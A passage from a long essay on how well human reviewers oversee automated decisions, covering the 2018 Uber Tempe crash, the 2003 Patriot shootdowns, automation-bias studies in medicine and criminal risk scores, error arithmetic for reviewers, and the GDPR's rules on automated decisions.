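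Automating only part of a task, so that the person keeps some of the work, may not prevent the loss. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a study of this trade-off, found that few researchers had tested this approach systematically and that their results were mixed. The work the person keeps probably has to include the part of the task they will need when the automation stops.

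A 2019 review of automated driving reported that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another activity before taking over. At 72 kilometres an hour, a car covers 540 metres in that time. The figure is second-hand, from Saghafian and colleagues, who analysed 12 articles found by searching a collection of research on automation in safety-critical industries for the word "oversight". The collection dates from November 2022, so it doesn't cover newer cars.

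Drivers can take the wheel within seconds of a warning. About 19 minutes before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the test car warned its operator that automated driving was about to switch off, and she took control three seconds later. But taking hold of the wheel doesn't show that someone understands the traffic, so a company that measures only how soon drivers touch the controls will overestimate how ready they are.

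### Tempe, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data and video of the operator to reconstruct the Tempe crash, which was introduced in the discussion of time budgets. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lets readers compare what the car detected with what the operator could have known.

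| Seconds before impact | What the car's software registered | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling in the next lane | Looking down, as the car comes out of a bend |
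| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly ahead, with no room left to steer round it; the software holds back braking for one second | Still looking down, with no alarm |
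| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Plans a gentle slowdown and sounds an alarm | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, at 63 kilometres an hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

In the middle column, the pedestrian's classification changes every second or so. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual behaviour of its type. Whenever it changed the type, it discarded the earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software therefore tracked a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still or driving along the next lane.

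None of this reached the operator. A tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement, but it displayed no alerts in the moments before the crash. It didn't show her that the software kept changing its classification, which would have been a good reason to slow down. She also got no signal when the software began to delay braking. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The company expected the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second.

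The software's designers were relying on an operator who was herself relying on the software. The car had a camera pointing at her, but nothing on board used it to check whether she was watching the road. Supervisors could have reviewed the recordings afterwards but said they rarely did. Her phone was streaming a television programme during the trip, and the video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the crash later happened.

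To prevent the crash, the operator did not need to know what the software had detected. The NTSB found that an attentive driver steering through the bend might not have spotted the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and the pedestrian was about 74 metres away, in view of a driver glancing ahead normally. The car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop, which left just under 2 seconds to see her, react and start braking hard. The operator looked up about one second before impact.

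The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing causes. It also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times herself in automated mode. Almost all of that experience suggested that looking away was safe. Most people would still blame her for watching television while responsible for a car, but a company that knew the research should have expected some operators to stop watching the road.

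Uber had also made the job harder while trying to make it easier. Its cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. A new tablet simplified the note-taking, so Uber removed the second person about five months before the crash. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she had nobody beside her who might have noticed the phone. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's term to cases like this, where training, procedures, design or further automation meant to solve a problem makes it worse.

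A better-timed alarm might have changed the outcome. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had set them to switch off in automated mode because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo ran a simulation that assumed perfect sensors and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her walking path and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

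When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's system on, phased out the one-second delay, and put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera that monitors whether the operator is watching and alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Tempe operator could have seen the danger through the windscreen, but soldiers who operate Patriot, a US system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, have to rely mostly on a screen.

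On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its rules for self-defence when it misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Military aircraft carry IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's IFF had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had probably lost power but seemed to the crew to be working normally. The crew therefore thought they were identifying themselves when the battery was receiving no reply.

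According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Tornado was about 26 kilometres from the battery, or one minute's flying time, when the Patriot missile hit it. But the soldiers thought they were facing a missile, and one flying twice as fast as the Tornado would have covered that distance in half a minute. They therefore had roughly tens of seconds to doubt a classification that, if correct, meant a missile was about to hit them.

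They had few ways to check it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists contributory factors including the system's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training, IFF procedures and the battery's "autonomous" operation. According to FlightGlobal, "autonomous" referred to the battery's communications equipment. It doesn't mean the battery fired by itself.

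The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found the same isolation across the whole air defence system. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not routinely share what they detected, although people assumed they did. The links and the software for matching one radar's targets with another's did not exist, so a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

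The Board also thought the way Patriot operated did not suit this war. The system was largely automatic, and the army trained crews to trust its software, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But over 30 days, crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With 60 batteries in the field, the Board estimated there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a system that misclassifies a friendly aircraft only once in a million observations will make about two dangerous errors in two million.

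Patriot did well at its intended job. The Board counted eight of its nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot also shot down a second coalition aircraft in the same war, and three airmen died in the two incidents. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%, which corresponds to two out of 11.

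Bainbridge's prediction about skills also fits the Patriot case. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the army admitted that its engagement officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". They had the least practice at recognising aircraft, which made up nearly everything in the sky.

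The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, improving identification friend or foe (IFF), and linking systems better. The better information needs to come before the added control. A crew with a veto but no new information would still have seen an incoming missile on its screen and had perhaps half a minute to decide that the display was wrong.

### Should people watch the system instead of the shot?

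Michael Santoro, a management professor, takes this last point much further in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. He thinks last-minute human override is least reliable in combat, where people most want it. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, one appears, and an operator must decide from its movements and timing whether it is dangerous.

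Defenders of human judgment say that such cues depend too much on context to put into software. Santoro replies that if the cues are regular enough to guide a person, a model can in principle use them, and if they aren't, the person is relying on intuition under stress. He also answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for any model. He argues that a situation too novel for a system trained on extensive data is unlikely to be easier for one tired soldier.

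Any rule for when to shoot has to balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro wants commanders to settle that trade-off beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to each operator in the moment. During operations, people would step in when they saw signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements or a run of strange outputs, but they would not second-guess individual shots.

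The Patriot case supports much of this. The faulty classification criteria were in place before the Tornado took off, and the soldiers had no better information than the computer. Santoro's argument is explicitly about operators in that position.

But the argument depends on that condition, which doesn't always hold. An operator may have a radio message that the software never received, or may be able to look out of a window. The model in service may also not use a cue that a model could in principle use. Uber had trained its operators to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk, but the Tempe car's software had no provision for them.

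A person watching for drift also needs enough events to see a pattern. If the benefits office's errors doubled from 40 to 80 a day, someone checking a decent sample would find out within days. Patriot crews had only 11 engagements in a month. A monitor could have raised the alarm after the first shootdown, which might have saved the second aircraft but not the Tornado. A soldier waiting for rare signs of breakdown also faces the vigilance problem Bainbridge described, although Santoro says monitors should have technical help.

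Santoro is right that a veto over single shots is a poor main safeguard when the person sees only what the machine shows. An operator with separate information should still have one, since letting them stop a shot has little downside. The obvious objection is that a wrongful veto could let a real threat through, and how much weight this deserves depends on the weapon and the war.

### Who or what is aware?

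In both accidents, people or machines had most of the information needed to prevent a death. The Tempe car's sensors had located the pedestrian, and its camera was filming the operator's face. The Tornado's crew knew their aircraft was friendly. Researchers disagree about whether to describe such cases as failures of awareness in one person or in the whole system of people and machines.

For Endsley, awareness is in people's heads. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006), by Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues, instead treats it as a property of the whole arrangement of people and tools. Each part holds some of the relevant information and passes it to others when they need it, by speaking, pointing, or updating a display. On this view, team members need compatible pictures of the situation rather than identical ones, because two people with different jobs will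 understand even the same screen differently.

Endsley replied in 2015 that a display can hold information but can't be aware of anything. The information does no good if nobody reads it or the reader misunderstands it. She also denied that her approach ignores teams, since shared situation awareness covers only what several people all need to know, and the rest of their knowledge can differ.

Salmon, Stanton and Guy Walker worry about the practical effects of locating awareness in individuals. When investigators write that an operator "lost situation awareness", they seem to be explaining what happened, but they are mostly identifying the last person who could have done something. The three researchers argue that systems lose awareness, and that investigators should trace how information failed to move. Endsley's approach need not lead to blame, though. A bad display can cause a person to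 lose awareness, and much of her work is about designing better displays.

The two sides would study the Tempe crash differently. Using Endsley's method, investigators would put operators in a simulator, stop it without warning, and ask what is on the road ahead. Stanton and colleagues would map which people and devices held each piece of information, and would quickly find that the camera's view of the operator was not passed on to anyone or anything until after the crash. An investigator would want both, but the map seems better for finding a missing connection, such as the one between Patriot batteries and the rest of the air defence system.

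An organisation that gives someone a duty to step in has to ask what that person will know when they need to act. A reviewer can't act on a fact stored in another department's database, even if the organisation as a whole "has" it.

### Seeing through the machine

Showing people more of what the machine has detected and what it plans to do helps them respond faster, but it can also make them worse at noticing when the machine is wrong.

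Baum and Laux distinguish between complementary and hybrid intelligence. In a complementary arrangement, the person could in principle reach the same judgment by independent means. Their example is breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a scan and the radiologist looks at the image, considers the patient's history, and decides on further tests. In a hybrid arrangement, the person's judgment depends on how the machine represents the situation. For example, a surgeon using an augmented-reality display sees tissue boundaries and risk zones drawn onto the patient's body, and could not form the same judgment without them.

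Baum and Laux treat the independence of a person's judgment from the system as a matter of degree, separate from whether the person is in or on the loop. That independence can also change over time. In their example, an intensive-care clinician supervising an early-warning system starts with their own sense of which patients are in danger. After long exposure to its alerts, the clinician comes to assess danger in the system's terms, even when overruling it. Baum and Laux call this arrangement precarious because it erodes the partial independence of judgment that effective oversight needs.

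By their test, the Tempe operator was in a complementary position because she had her own view of the road, though she didn't use it. The Patriot crew were attentive, but they were much closer to the hybrid end, since they could see a distant aircraft only through the radar and the software that mislabelled it.

This exposes a weakness in shared situation awareness as a goal. The Patriot crew and their computer agreed completely about what was approaching, so measuring the match between them at that moment would have produced a perfect score. A close match shows that information has passed from the machine to the person, but it is very little evidence that the information is true.

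Operators should still see the machine's picture of the situation, but they should also have a source that doesn't pass through the same software, such as a windscreen, a second radar or a telephone line to headquarters. An operator who doesn't know that a car is about to change lanes can't object in time, and surgeons use augmented reality because it shows them things they need to see. Baum and Laux also suggest designing systems to flag when the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

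The benefits reviewers can use the applicant's payslips as an independent source. A reviewer who reads only the software's summary will see an income above the limit and a refusal that follows from it. The payslips would show two modest wages that add up to less than the software's total, but opening them and doing the sum takes much of the 86 seconds available for each application.

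## How well do people catch errors when they check decisions one at a time?

A reviewer who opens the payslips has the information to catch the double-counted wage, but people often fail to act on information in front of them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI, which the instructions described as 96% accurate. The researchers had edited the AI's answers by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, then none. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

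The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. At the start they did worse than the AI, so they must have overturned some of its correct answers. Later they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it.

Each recording had only two possible answers, and on the last ten the AI always gave the wrong one. The physicians' 58% accuracy therefore means that they rejected 58% of the bad advice, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

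### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. It is meant to help people notice when the AI is wrong by having them form their own view first.

Answering before they saw the AI's answer didn't help the physicians. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so they could still hear what they needed to in the recordings. But on the last ten recordings, where switching to the AI's answer always meant switching from right to wrong, their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their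 trust in the system.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so.

The trial has limits. Eighteen of those counted as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Nobody examined a patient, and few real systems would fail completely within 40 cases. The stages always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make the last stage hard to interpret. On the other hand, a busy clinic would add fatigue and time pressure.

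Many people still recommend that reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the system's answer. The breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too*, calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. One trial with 24 people in each group isn't enough to refute that, and the habit may help physicians keep their skills, but an organisation shouldn't assume it works.

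### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, a person doesn't notice that the system has gone wrong. In a commission error, a person follows the system without considering information that contradicts it. For example, a benefits reviewer who never opens the payslips makes an omission error. The reviewer makes a commission error if they open the payslips, see a total below the limit, and approve the refusal anyway because they assume the computer is right.

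Some omission errors come from complacency like the Tempe operator's. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational for people to shift their attention to other tasks when a system works reliably.

People also make the opposite mistake of overturning or ignoring correct outputs. They tend to forgive another person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's, so seeing an algorithm make one error can lead them to discount its good advice. Sterz and colleagues also mention that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel needed.

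*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* describes cardiologists who did not always follow correct advice from an AI. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. They misdiagnosed severe cases about 21% of the time without help and only slightly less often with the AI, even though it had given every severe case a high probability of severe disease. Most of the errors involved a form of the disease with less obvious measurements. The cardiologists were faster and more consistent with the AI.

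### When does review remove more errors than it adds?

Both failures matter because a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − c) is the errors that reviewers miss, and (1 − e)f is the errors that they introduce. In the benefits office, e is 4%, which gives these results for 1,000 applications:

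| Wrong decisions corrected (c) | Correct decisions overturned (f) | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 1% | 20 | 9.6 | about 30 |
| 50% | 2.1% | 20 | 20 | about 40 |
| 50% | 3% | 20 | 28.8 | about 49 |
| 67% | 3% | 13 | 28.8 | about 42 |

Review breaks even when reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct, which happens when (1 − e)f = ec. Solving for f gives ec/(1 − e), which is 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.96, or about 2.1% of correct decisions overturned. The threshold is this low because the office makes 24 correct decisions for every wrong one. Reviewers who catch half of all errors still introduce more errors than they correct if they overturn one correct decision in 40.

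The last row of the table shows what may happen if a manager tells reviewers to be more suspicious. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues and intervenes when the evidence seems strong enough. The row starts from the reviewer with c = 50% and f = 1%, and assumes that their levels of suspicion about right and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, as in standard signal detection theory. If this reviewer intervenes on weaker evidence, so that f rises to 3%, c rises to about 67%, and the office ends up with 42 errors, more than with no review. To raise c without raising f, reviewers need better information, more skill or more time.

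The same arithmetic applies to the heart sound recordings. On the first ten, the AI was wrong 10% of the time and the physicians about 18.5%. The physicians must therefore have overturned at least 9.5% of the AI's correct answers if they corrected none of its errors, and about 21% if they corrected all of them.

The formula gives every error equal weight, but an office may consider some errors worse than others. If reviewers mostly approve people the software wrongly refused, and their own mistakes are mostly payments to people who narrowly fail to qualify, 49 errors after review could be better than 40 without it.

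### Mammograms

Some of the starkest evidence of automation bias comes from breast radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

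| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Because the comparison is between different mammograms, it doesn't show how many of those 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and often wrong.

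*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems by using a commercial system and having the same people read the same cases twice. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without AI but only 39% with it.

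More surprisingly, readers did better on healthy cases when they saw the software's false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, with three marks that the software had scored between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without AI but only two did with it, and the low scores may have reassured them.

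The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without. Pesapane thinks the eye-tracking explains the mechanism, but a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to account for most of a fall from 71% to 39%. Some readers probably looked at the right place and decided it was nothing.

This was a small study, and the researchers deliberately chose cases so that the software was wrong on nearly half of them. All ten readers worked without AI first, so the order could have affected the results.

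Other studies found that AI improved radiologists' overall performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 study of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, radiologists distinguished mammograms with cancer from those without more accurately when they used AI. Pesapane also describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

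These results are consistent with the Nottingham ones. If software is usually right, people who follow it will do better on the many cases it gets right and worse on the few it gets wrong. A hospital's radiologists could therefore become more accurate overall after it buys an AI system, even if they become worse at catching the cancers the system misses. Higher overall accuracy is a good reason to use the software, but it doesn't show that people are good at catching its errors.

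### Risk scores

Green and Chen studied people who, like the judge in Green's example of human oversight, see a risk score and then decide for themselves. They paid 554 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each worker assessed 25 real defendants, whose outcomes the researchers knew from court records. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a risk assessment program's prediction.

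The payment for each prediction depended on

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. If the defendant kept to the terms, a prediction of 0% scored 1, a prediction of 50% scored 0.75, and a prediction of 100% scored nothing. Under this rule, people earn most on average by giving their honest estimate.

The program left plenty of room for improvement. Given one defendant who broke the terms and one who didn't, it would rate the one who broke them as riskier only about 67% of the time. Yet people who saw its predictions did worse than the program alone. Those who felt more confident tended to be less accurate, and people's opinions of the program's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

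Their use of the program also differed by race. When it suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have predicted, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly if the defendant was black. They were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the program did if the defendant was black. An organisation that calculates only an average c and f could miss this kind of problem, so it should also compare c and f across groups of applicants.

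Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the scores. Nearly all of them made people more accurate than they were unaided. But to catch errors, people must rely on the program more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and they didn't do so with any of the presentations. The participants in both studies were laypeople, and judges or loan officers might do better.

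### When a person improves the result

Single experiments can mislead, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is roughly what a reviewer does.

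The differences below are in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

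People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the screen layout and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
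|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors in the bird task to cut its error rate from 27% to 10%. In the hotel review task, they overturned at least 5% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

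The experiments varied so much that no single average can predict how a particular office will do, and they used AI systems that are now several years old. If software keeps improving and reviewers don't, more workplaces will go from resembling the bird task, where a person improved the decisions, to resembling the hotel-review task, where a person made them worse. An organisation might still want a reviewer for reasons other than accuracy.

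It may help to ask people only for the judgments that the software can't make reliably. Sterz and colleagues describe a system that produces a set of possible answers, built to include the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it without asking anyone; otherwise, a person picks from the set. For some tasks, people limited to the set chose more accurately than people with a free choice. Using single answers without review prevents people from mistakenly overriding correct ones, but it also means nobody catches the wrong ones.

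### How to test a reviewer

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant some and count how many they catch. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard. Medical researchers already do this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms after researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, a change small enough to be plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately incorrect advice in about a third of cases.

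The benefits office could add five false decisions to each day's files and remove them before any letters go out. After 20 working days, it would have planted 100 errors. If reviewers caught 50, their true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overestimate the catch rate. They should include double-counted wages, for instance, and not just obvious errors such as a birth year of 1850.

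Planted errors measure c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, but not f, the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. To find f, an experienced caseworker can recheck every decision that reviewers overturned, which is only about 30 a day if c is 50% and f is 1%. Suppose about 20 of the 30 were real mistakes by the software. The other ten were wrongly overturned, which gives an f of roughly 1%. If reviewers catch half of all errors and caught 20, the software probably made about 40.

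The office should also compare review with no review. For a sample of applications, it can record the software's decision, the decision of a caseworker who never sees the software's answer, and the decision after normal review. A panel with plenty of time then works out the right answer for each application. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards of success: review should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than a person alone. The office should use the first, tougher standard if the realistic alternative is to run the software without reviewers. A person alone is the fairer comparison where the law or ethics rule out full automation.

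Many organisations instead track how often reviewers override the software, because the log already records it. This is a poor measure because the override rate, ec + (1 − e)f, counts correct and mistaken overrides together. A benefits reviewer who catches half the errors (c = 50%) and overturns 1% of correct decisions (f = 1%) overrides about 3% of all decisions and cuts the errors from 40 to about 30. A reviewer who catches no errors and overturns 3% of correct decisions also overrides about 3%, but raises the errors from 40 to about 69.

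A low override rate is just as ambiguous, so managers can't conclude from it that the software is good or that the reviewers are lazy. If reviewers override two decisions in 1,000, the software may have made only two mistakes, both of which they caught, or it may have made 40, of which they caught two.

A high rate of disagreement with a tool also doesn't show, by itself, whether people were right to disagree. Green and Chen cite a study of Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk assessment in every decision about release before trial. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. Judges clearly disagreed with it often, since the actual rate rose slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level.

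Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it changes their minds. After a year, a department would have a record of where radiologists and the AI disagreed, and could check which was right. The record would not include cases where both made the same mistake.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A test can show that reviewers miss errors without showing why. Sterz and colleagues offer a useful list of things to check. They argue that a person is effective at oversight if and only if the person has all four of the following:

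- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A benefits reviewer lacks it if the "stop" button doesn't work, or if managers routinely reinstate whatever the reviewer stopped.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would achieve. A reviewer who can't open the payslips doesn't have it.
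- Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A reviewer who only wants to clear the queue before lunch fails this condition.

What an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone who oversees a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem.

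Sterz and colleagues take the first three conditions from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility, and they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this account, an office can't fairly hold a reviewer responsible for missing an error if it gives the reviewer no way to discover it. Overseers seem to feel something similar. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

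One measure can strengthen some of the conditions and weaken others. Requiring reviewers to write a report each time they override the software may make them pay more attention, but it may also lead them to leave a doubtful decision alone to avoid the report. A hiring manager who also has to check the software for unfairness may want to invite only the candidates it ranks highest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't stop someone with bad intentions from taking a reviewer's job, but making the job satisfying makes good intentions more likely.

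The heart-sound trial is hard to explain with this account, because the physicians could give any answer they liked, could hear the recordings, and had no obvious reason to want wrong diagnoses. Sterz and colleagues could fairly reply that the physicians lacked epistemic access, since most of them didn't realise that the AI had failed. But then an organisation can give its reviewers all the relevant information and still not know whether they have epistemic access until it tests them.

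### Checklists or experiments?

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, so someone will have to judge whether the oversight complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes of testing. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias, and has a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override the right outputs.

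Checklists require few resources, but the benefits office could meet every item on one and still have reviewers who catch only 5% of errors. Experiments measure how many errors reviewers catch, but they require people who know how to run them, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

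That order seems wrong for decisions with a known right answer. Checking a hundred planted errors at 86 seconds each would take less than two and a half hours of the benefits reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing them. An office could run this test first, then use the checklist to look for the cause of a bad result.

Fairness is harder to test because people define it in several ways, and no system can satisfy them all at once. An auditor who plants an unfair decision has to choose a definition first, and a reviewer who approves the decision may be using a different one. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and small businesses would struggle to know whether theirs complied.

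It is also unclear how often to repeat a test. Langer and colleagues mention software updates and changes of staff as possible triggers, and the error formula gives a reason to retest after updates. If a new version of the benefits software made 20 errors a day instead of 40, reviewers who still corrected half the errors and overturned 1% of the correct decisions would correct 10 errors a day and introduce 9.8. Their work would barely change the total number of errors, whereas before the update it reduced the total by about ten a day.

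## What do laws require of the person in the loop?

Several laws require human involvement in decisions that matter to people, so an office may have to keep its reviewers even if they introduce nearly as many errors as they correct. Because the laws differ on who must act, when, and with what power, an organisation whose reviewers satisfy one law can still break another.

### "Solely" automated decisions

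Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this right as a ban that applies without anyone having to invoke it. The ban has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

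Where an exception applies, the person affected can still obtain "human intervention", give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 guarantees these rights when the exception is based on a contract or consent, and the court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee them too.

Article 22 therefore involves people in two ways. A decision falls outside the ban if a person takes a real part in making it, and if an exception lets the software decide alone, a person must be available to intervene when the applicant asks. Article 22 defines both roles vaguely. It sets no minimum amount of work and no deadline, and it doesn't state that the person who intervenes must be able to change the outcome, though intervention would mean little without that power. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier add that it is almost impossible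 for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

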